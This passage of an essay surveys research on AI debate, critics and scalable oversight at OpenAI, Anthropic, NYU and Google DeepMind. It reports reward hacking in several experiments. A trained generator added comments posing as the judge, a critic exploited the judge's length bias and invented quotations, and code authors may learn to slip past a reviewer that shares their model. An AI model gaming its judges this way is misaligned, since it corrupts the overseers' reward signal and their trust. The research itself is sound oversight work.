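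Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to assess the comments, but that they struggled with code they did not maintain. She had several times thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. OpenAI therefore watches what developers do with the comments. She said this provided extra training signals for recursive reward modelling, so the team was still thinking about the 2018 idea four years after Leike brought it to OpenAI and more than a year after he left.

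### Reviewing code and rewarding it

The code reviewer that OpenAI ships is different from the automated checks it uses during training to reward models for writing code. The checks try to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. False alarms are much less of a problem in training because no developer has to read them, whereas a missed mistake earns reward. The checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code would not have, such as exactly what the instructions required.

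Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same verifier both to train a model and to review code. A model optimised too heavily to pass the verifier's checks may write overly cautious or stylised code, or learn habits that make it a worse reviewer. They therefore train reviewing as a separate task, though they also monitor how well the reviewer grades code written by Codex.

The popular reviewer shows that OpenAI has trained a released model to be a critic, but not that it uses critics to train the models it releases. The training checks come closer to that use. Trębacz and colleagues call them reward models, but do not explain how they work, whether any of them write critiques, or whether OpenAI uses similar ones outside programming. Their account supports the claim that OpenAI rewards coding models with automated checks, but does not show that the company has a verifier that can judge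 any kind of work.

### A critic without an opponent

The Codex reviewer keeps the part of debate that makes judging easier. It finds a specific problem and shows where it is, so a person only has to check a claim much smaller than "this program is correct". In a test on problems that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones using a small fraction of the computation that writing the code had taken. That fits Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, although the test could not count problems that nobody had found before.

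OpenAI's reviewer does not face an author who argues back. In debate, the author has a reason to expose a false criticism, and the critic loses reward if the author convinces the judge. OpenAI instead trains the reviewer for precision and relies on developers to check its comments. This works well enough when checking a comment takes a minute, but less well when it takes an hour and a busy developer may simply dismiss the comment.

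A debate opponent also earns reward by attacking, whereas the Codex reviewer should often leave no comment. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. On the others, it may have found no problem, or found a possible one but with too little confidence to report it. OpenAI recognises the related danger that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz said that some people had already started to rely on the reviewer in this way.

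Debate would also change how the author behaves, because the author loses reward whenever a criticism succeeds. OpenAI has not reported training Codex as an author and a reviewer that compete for reward, though Google DeepMind has tested this arrangement. Without this competition, the author may learn to write code that the reviewer fails to question. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for both jobs, which increases the risk because the two may share blind spots.

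OpenAI looks for signs of this by comparing reviews of human code with reviews of Codex's code. Developers changed their code after 53% of comments on human pull requests and 46% of comments on Codex's. The reviewer also found known problems more reliably in human code, and its performance fell more on model-written code when it was given less computation. Trębacz and colleagues consider the results similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much, and note that the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty. That is plausible, but the gaps are in the direction that shared blind spots would produce, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure whether a model is learning to avoid its own checks.

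## Debate with human and model judges at Anthropic and NYU, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic might have seemed the lab most likely to adopt debate or amplification. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, co-wrote both 2018 papers. Amanda Askell, who had urged labs to test debate with people in place of models, also joined the company. The two methods therefore had a supporter at Anthropic with control over staff and computing power, so the lack of one does not explain why the company has made little production use of them.

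Anthropic supported research on debate, much of it with Bowman's group at New York University (NYU). Amodei's part is harder to establish. He is one of several dozen authors credited only with contributing to models or infrastructure on a 2022 Anthropic paper about how to test scalable oversight. He helped write the 2018 papers, but that doesn't show he was still pressing for the methods years later.

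### Arguments for readers in a hurry

The NYU group's first debate experiments used people in every role. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset the group had compiled about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. People who only skim a story usually get its questions wrong. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any arguments or quotations shown with it.

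The quotations helped the judges, who were most accurate when they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments. In a later survey, a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked separately, so none had answered another's points. The group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of replies by professional writers. It also gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 72% of the time with the arguments and replies and 75% of the time without them, a difference small enough to be chance.

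One question was about what an alien ship mainly wants. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same passage, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That was true and decisive, but no quotation could prove it, and a judge with five minutes could not read the whole story to check.

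### Sandwiching

If a system is better than every expert, nobody can mark its answers, so an experiment on it can't show whether a method of supervision worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people use the model to do the task as well as they can without expert help, and experts mark the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that was trained on both good and debunked research, and clinicians would check the advice. If a method lets non-experts match experts, it might also let experts supervise a model that knows more than they do.

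In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The tasks were QuALITY, with a five-minute limit, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
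| Model alone, with its best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The samples were small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants in each task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which nobody could tell them if they were really supervising a system more capable than themselves.

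Participants in this test used ordinary chat rather than debate, and worked out their own ways to catch the model's mistakes. One was to reset the conversation and ask about each possible answer separately, then look for inconsistencies. This is close to the cross-examination that OpenAI's debate team had added to its rules. Even so, participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. Bowman and colleagues hoped that others would try debate in similar experiments, but debate would have to meet a demanding standard, because talking to an existing chatbot had already raised people's accuracy by 18 and 28 percentage points with no opponent and no new training.

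### Students from the debate team

For its next experiment, the NYU group recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of the university's debate team (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). This time only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, and could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

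The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who must defend the wrong answer half the time. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which nobody argues against the model's answer. Most later experiments on debate have used the same baseline. But a model trained by RLHF may well be right more than half the time, so a method can beat consultancy without beating RLHF as labs use it.

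Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

The judges' scores look much less impressive than their accuracy. Each judge tried to maximise

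$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who is 99% sure scores almost zero if right but about −6.6 if wrong. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. The typical consultancy judge would therefore have done better by declining to choose at the start, and the typical debate judge only slightly worse. The rounds cost points, but confident mistakes cost many more.

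The judges' confidence matters because the group planned to use it as the reward. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Bowman (2023) said that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of the questions. The students had already come in for several hours a week over several months, so he saw no easy way to make the method much more reliable.

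Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 repeated its quotations and seldom addressed its opponent's points. It also argued for wrong answers so badly that judges in consultancies were more accurate when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues expected debate to become useful as models got better at arguing and deceiving. On this evidence, a lab in 2023 had little immediate reason to use debate, because its models did not yet argue for wrong answers well enough to make consultancy fail.

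### Training Claude 2 to debate

Bowman and his Anthropic colleague Tamera Lanham had by then drafted a joint agenda that changed the 2018 design. Their debaters argue freely, without narrowing the dispute to a single point, and the judge practises on many questions with known answers. The judge considers the whole exchange and can leave it undecided, which limits the damage from obfuscated arguments because a judge who can't follow a case doesn't have to accept it. In return, the agenda gives up on questions whose simplest sound argument is too complex for any person to follow. Bowman acknowledged that the 2018 proposal had aimed at those questions.

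The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the company's first training runs under this agenda, which Ansh Radhakrishnan led. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because the models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each write one argument about a QuALITY question without seeing the other's. A judge model that could not see the story the question was about then chose between the two arguments.

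Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the raw scores that the judge model gave the two answers before converting them into probabilities. The debaters' rewards were

$$R_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad R_B = -R_A.$$

If the judge put 75% on answer A and 25% on B, the first debater's reward was about 1.1 and the second's was about −1.1. If the judge put 95% on A, the rewards were about 2.9 and −2.9. Early runs added a bonus from an ordinary preference model, but the debaters learned about as well without it.

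In the full version, the judge trained at the same time, learning to predict the correct answers to the training questions. After 50 steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge given only the question and the two answers, without the arguments, stayed at about 67%.

The gain was real, but it came from training the judge, since each figure pools debates between debaters of many different strengths. Debate's supporters most wanted to see stronger debaters make the judge more accurate, and that did not clearly happen. Training the judge also required known answers, which a lab would not have for the work that debate is meant to supervise. The plan was to train a judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and test whether it worked on a new kind of task. According to the update, the biggest obstacle was the shortage of suitable tasks.

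Anthropic had now trained a language model by a form of debate, which OpenAI never reported doing. But Anthropic treated the runs as research, and the update does not connect them to any model that customers used.

### More persuasive debaters

Two 2024 papers gave clearer support to the idea that better debaters help the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) had several co-authors from Anthropic. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 possible arguments at each turn, and a model that could not see the story under debate picked the most persuasive one. They did no training. Debates lasted three rounds and totalled at most 900 words. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

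| Judge's accuracy | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Model judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and less accurate when the consultants were. Becoming more persuasive helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, so on these questions at least, it was easier to argue for the right answer than for a wrong one. The debaters could be made more persuasive without anyone knowing the right answers, which is what a lab would want from a training signal.

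However, the comparison with consultancy made debate look better than it was, because the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or not. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which made it less likely to agree with whoever was speaking. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates.

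In training, the model wrote two versions of its next speech in a half-finished debate, and the debate continued from each to the end. The judge's final confidence showed which version had worked better, and training made that version more likely. The debaters were never told which answers were correct. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with versions that had only learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. Training consultants the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

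Arnesen and colleagues also separated the possible reasons for debate's advantage. Averaged over the training run, the results were:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points, 7 of which came from hearing a case for each side. At most 2 points could have come from the debaters answering each other, and differences in training may explain some of that gain. In another test, judges were as accurate after a single round with no rebuttals as after two rounds. The 2018 proposal relied on rebuttal to expose lies, but the researchers found little sign that rebuttal affected the judge's decisions.

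### Quotations or arguments?

In all the successful debates so far, the judge could not see the story. In the two experiments where the judge could look at it, if only briefly, debate did not help. Perhaps the debaters were passing on quotations that the judge needed, and their arguments contributed little. The first NYU study, in which quotations helped and arguments did not, supports this explanation. So does the result from Arnesen and colleagues, whose debaters gave speeches with almost twice as many quoted words after they were trained to win. Bowman noted that if a QuALITY debate went on long enough, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could read that and ignore the debate.

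Tests without a hidden text have been less encouraging. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called it "a little bit disappointing" that Google DeepMind had found no benefit from debate on exam-style questions with a weaker model as judge. He also mentioned preliminary positive results from Charlie George at Elicit, a company that grew out of Ought, where GPT-3.5 had judged debates between much stronger models on general-knowledge questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the later evidence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, without hidden text, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

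The figures from the student debates are evidence against part of the criticism. Consultants quoted 5.8% of the story on average and debaters 3.5%, yet the consultants' judges did worse, so the amount of text quoted can't explain the difference. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can rely on a claim in a debate because the opponent would have attacked it if it were false. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that two opponents will between them quote the passages that matter, while a dishonest consultant will leave them out. Debate would then still work by relaying evidence, but the evidence would be better.

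For some purposes that would be enough. An engineer with an hour to review sixty changed files is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the story. If an opponent quotes the line that drops the session check, the engineer doesn't need a brilliant argument. Competition during training also seems to affect what models present. The consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained quoted less and repeated themselves more as training went on. They also got better at convincing one judge without becoming equally convincing to another, whereas the trained debaters' success carried over to a different judge almost perfectly.

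Giving the judge the missing information would not be enough for the physics problems in OpenAI's experiments, where the judge could see everything and still not follow the reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the reading experiments, the debaters knew what was in the story. In a task such as wiring a house, he said, they might know more in a different way. For this reason, Bowman's group had built a harder test from graduate-level science questions that non-specialists usually get wrong even with half an hour and a search engine. In December 2023, Bowman said that models were not yet good enough to debate these questions.

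### People and models as judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues used much stronger models and hid no text from the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The human part of the study divided 507 participants among several conditions, balanced so that about half of the participants in each began with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

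Among people who read a debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. Among people who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. This is good evidence that debate can change mistaken people's minds, but the effect is modest. The debate group's percentages are consistent with a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. That group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small.

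Debate had mixed effects on model judges. When the models were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Claude's drop was just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told models to start from a particular belief, right or wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, since some models did correct their judgements.

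The human judges gained more from debate but were still much less accurate than most of the models. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from a debate. A lab choosing a judge for these particular claims would pick GPT-5.2 over the average participant, with or without a debate. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma should worry a lab, because they show that a debater can persuade a model to abandon a good initial answer.

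Panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion led those in the minority to switch to the majority's view, and judges with the right answer switched more often than judges with the wrong one. Panels of different models did benefit from discussion when they had seven members. Human judges did best when they voted without discussion and confident votes counted for more, which raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

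### Who would judge the debates in training?

These differences matter because a lab that trained a model by debate would probably use another model as the judge for most of the work. Reinforcement learning needs many verdicts, and people are slow to produce them. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of paid judging in an experiment that involved no training. On their questions, human judges were also 12 points more accurate than model judges with debate. Replacing people with a model would therefore have lost more accuracy than the 10 points people gained from debate over consultancy.

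A lab could have people judge a sample of debates and train a model to predict their verdicts, as the 2018 paper proposed. The model would then reproduce any consistent errors in those verdicts, and the debaters would learn to exploit whatever mistakes the model added. Random errors by the judge only add noise to the reward, but if a certain kind of bad argument reliably wins, the debaters learn to produce it. The 2026 study didn't train its debaters, so its results can't show how much they would learn to exploit a judge's errors.

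The experiments at NYU and Anthropic had shown that debate could make the supervisor more accurate. But labs want a model that gives better answers after training on the supervisor's verdicts, and Michael pointed out in his 2024 talk that nobody in this line of work had yet shown that. He thought models were still not very good at debating or judging. He expected debate to need a lot of human feedback, and investment on the scale of existing RLHF systems, before it could compete with them.

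Anthropic was one of the few organisations that could have paid to use debate, but it had already adopted a cheaper form of AI feedback for Claude. In this method, Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against a list of written principles, without an opponent. A team proposing debate in 2024 would have had to ask for a second system as large as the first, and to justify it with a four-point gain in judges' accuracy on questions about science-fiction stories.

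## Debate at Google DeepMind, 2019 to 2026

Google DeepMind has published the most thorough test so far of debate as a training method, but it appeared seven years after Irving joined the company. He first worked on human feedback there, as he had at OpenAI. By 2022 he led DeepMind's scalable alignment team. That year, Daniel Filan opened episode 16 of AXRP, "Preparing for Debate AI", by asking him what had happened to debate. Irving was there to discuss three papers he had co-written, none of which was an experiment in debate. One used language models to find faults in other language models, another trained a model to support its answers with quotations, and the third estimated the uncertainty of reward models.

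### Sparrow

The same programme produced Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search the web for evidence. DeepMind built it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Irving was one of the project's three supervisors.

Raters judged Sparrow either by picking the best of several replies or by trying to make it break a single rule, such as not offering financial advice. DeepMind trained reward models on both kinds of judgement, then used them to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time.

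This was RLHF with narrower questions for the raters and a source next to the answer. But Glaese and colleagues had chosen a chatbot partly to gain experience and build infrastructure for using dialogue to supervise models. They thought models might later argue for and against their own outputs to help a person judge them.

They illustrated the need for this with one of Sparrow's conversations. A user who wanted help finding a boyfriend asked for someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and was clearly not male. When the researchers discussed whether this was a good reply, one objected that it assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, and the first agreed. Another noticed that Sparrow had not made clear that it has no gender. Glaese and colleagues thought that sufficiently capable models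 could supply such corrections, and could also point out when a quotation was out of context.

DeepMind's plan in 2022 was therefore much like OpenAI's, with RLHF first and debate later. Glaese and colleagues knew that early evidence for debate was mixed, since critiques had helped people find flaws in summaries but written arguments had not helped them answer reading-comprehension questions. They also said that Sparrow's rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. Two of the project's lead authors, McAleese and Trębacz, later worked on trained critics at OpenAI.

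### Irving's move to government

Irving kept working on the theory of debate at DeepMind. He and his colleague Jonah Brown-Cohen developed the protocols presented in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which they wrote with Piliouras. In 2024 he left for the UK government's AI institute and became its chief scientist. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* covers the institute's work on evaluating frontier models and attacking them to find weaknesses. The institute can study debate and publish the results, but it doesn't decide how Google trains Gemini. Irving has also announced a new alignment research organisation, which launched as Sequent and was soon renamed Resolution.

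Debate might be useful to a government as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case in which training by debate helps to produce an honest system. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, their safety case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

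Training must converge because the theorems about debate apply only when both debaters are close to their best strategies. The model must also explore enough, because training cannot reward an argument that the model never tries. Even if the other assumptions held, obfuscated arguments would let a dishonest debater win, and prover-estimator debate rules this out only under assumptions of its own. A safety case like this could give a lab a reason to adopt debate unrelated to selling a better product. But in 2025 a lab would have had very little evidence for the first step, that debate gives a capable model a trustworthy reward during training.

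The project at Google DeepMind continued without Irving. Kenton, Brown-Cohen and Shah worked on both of its main experiments, published in 2024 and 2026. Rory Greig, who had worked on Sparrow, was a joint first author of the 2026 paper. Google's project was better able to survive the loss of its best-known advocate than OpenAI's, which published nothing more on debate after Barnes and Christiano's report of December 2020.

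### When the judge can see everything

In the successful experiments at NYU and Anthropic, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable.

The study used nine tasks and sampled 128 questions from each. Every question had one right and one wrong answer. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in earlier experiments. In another five, nothing was hidden from the judge, and the questions covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The ninth task combined text with images. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, and four different models were used in turn as the judge.

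On the tasks with a hidden article, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering without help. But all of the judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so debate was a poor substitute for the missing information. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with the judge answering alone |
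|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues suspected that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. The two judges of intermediate strength are therefore the best guide to scalable oversight, and debate helped them only slightly or not at all. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline.

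The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, as the theory requires, but the judge had failed to use the information. Half of the debates about misconceptions involved an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted in whichever way suited its answer. People had used the same trick in OpenAI's debate about the iceberg.

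The results were more encouraging when the models could choose which answer to defend, as they would in training. On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed with it would be 84% accurate but useless as a source of reward, because right and wrong answers would earn the same. Judges facing a single consultant behaved somewhat like this, finding it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones.

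This is probably a good trade-off for training, because rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, whereas accepting a wrong one rewards faulty reasoning. The benefit does not show up in the judge's overall accuracy, which was no better on any type of task when the model faced an opponent than when it argued alone as a consultant.

Kenton and colleagues only prompted these models and did not train any of them to debate. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning had prepared the judges to answer questions but not to weigh two sides of an argument. Honesty training may also have made the debaters worse at defending wrong answers. But judges did not become significantly more accurate when debaters chose the most persuasive of four possible arguments, or when debates went from one round to three. The first result was a mildly bad sign for training debaters, because choosing among several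 arguments is a rough imitation of training. A product team in 2024 would have seen that debate was much more expensive than asking the weak judge directly and produced verdicts that were about as good.

### Training a Gemini model by debate

The study that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 tested training directly. It used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Each debate had three steps:

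1. The model, playing a generator called Alice, reasoned privately about a problem and then wrote a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, played a critic called Bob. It read Alice's solution but not her private reasoning, then wrote a short critique.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right.

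Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest, so if she won six votes out of eight, she earned 0.75 and he earned 0.25. These rewards trained the model in both roles, but the judge never changed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker judge was supervising a stronger model for most of the run.

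The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. They also ran a version in which a program rewarded Alice for matching the answer key. For debate and ordinary RLAIF, they used the key only to measure the model's actual performance, not to train it.

As in the 2018 proposal, a lab would need the full exchange only for training, so it would discard the critic afterwards. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that Bob may lie as long as the resulting pressure makes Alice's solutions correct and well behaved. This requirement is much weaker than the 2018 hope that both debaters would end up telling the truth.

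### Peak accuracy and how long it lasted

The model's best accuracy on the test problems depended on the source of its reward:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 percentage points. Verified answers gained 4.7, which is roughly the most that a perfect judge could have added. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

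$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

The percentage is uncertain because its numerator and denominator are both small. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its confidence interval, and the other figures stayed the same, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The researchers pooled four runs of debate and three with the judge alone, but ran the version with verified answers only once. They also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates the certainty of their results.

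A two-point gain might not justify the extra trouble of debate. The more useful result was that accuracy with debate levelled off and stayed near its peak through many more training steps, whereas accuracy with the judge alone rose and then fell.

Comparing peaks favours ordinary RLAIF, because the researchers used the answer key to find the best point in each run. Without a key, a lab could easily train past that point and release a model that had already got worse. Training past the peak does much less harm with debate.

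The judge itself shows what was going wrong. Kenton and colleagues measured how well it separated right solutions from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the same for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

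In a hypothetical set of 100 solutions, 75 are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.73. If the generator then learns some persuasive tricks, and the judge accepts 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, the share accepted rises from 75% to 94%. This raises the reward, but the MCC falls to 0.34. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

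Without a critic, Alice learned the crude trick of adding comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice did not learn this trick, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

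When the researchers also trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, it learned to exploit the judge faster. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, whereas mathematical skills are more problem-specific. If they are right, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil a large training run.

Simpler remedies did worse than the ordinary method. When the team asked the judge which of two solutions was better, as in RLHF, the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline.

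### What the critic learned

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every prompt. Accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalising the critic for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless something restricts them.

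Even with the limit, many critiques were poor. Bob pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but he also used bold type and capital letters, complained about trivial ambiguities, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

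In 150 words, Bob can point out that a code change no longer cancels old sessions, but he may not be able to explain how two distant parts of a program interfere under heavy load, the sort of fault a reviewer most needs help with. Kenton and colleagues recognise that the limit could stop Bob from explaining a subtle error, and want to find a less restrictive way to control him.

The researchers also tried using the answer key to set Bob's reward, without showing it to him. He improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, but he learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for reaching the right verdict himself. He could often tell whether Alice was right without being able to convince the judge, a difficulty OpenAI had found in its early critic models.

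Debate also made training slower and more complicated. The team cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two players stable. The model took longer to reach its peak because only about half of each batch improved Alice's solutions. The two roles may also have interfered with each other because they shared one set of weights.

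Another experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A critic still helped, and letting Alice reply to the critic raised accuracy further, almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. This result is important for scalable oversight because judges who can't solve the problem themselves most need a debate. But it is tentative because the arguments were bad. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and she replied with accusations in capital letters.

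Mathematics was also an unusually convenient test, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and that decision could be checked against the key. On a question of taste or a difficult trade-off, there may be no agreed answer, and a persuasive bad argument could be much harder to spot. But even in mathematics, Bob could find a real gap in Alice's reasoning without showing that her answer was wrong. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, which is work that debate is supposed to spare it.

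Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to become more important because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which is impractical to check by hand. Even in programming, a lab wants code that is easy to maintain, not just code that passes its tests. If Kenton and colleagues are right, labs will have more reason to want something like debate than they had in 2022, when most of the requests used to train InstructGPT were short enough that a person could judge the answer by reading it.

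### Does the critic need training?

Other experiments in 2026 used stronger models than the early work on debate, and their results differ on which parts of the method matter. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, who also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms and the judge became less reliable. Wells and colleagues had restricted how long their starting model could reason because it could already solve most of the problems. Google's researchers avoided this restriction by using harder problems.

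A generator can improve even while a critic is fooling the judge, as long as right solutions still win more often than wrong ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the critic is so persuasive that right solutions win only 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%. The generator still does better by being right. Accuracy collapses when right solutions lose this advantage, which seems to have happened in Google's early runs without a word limit.

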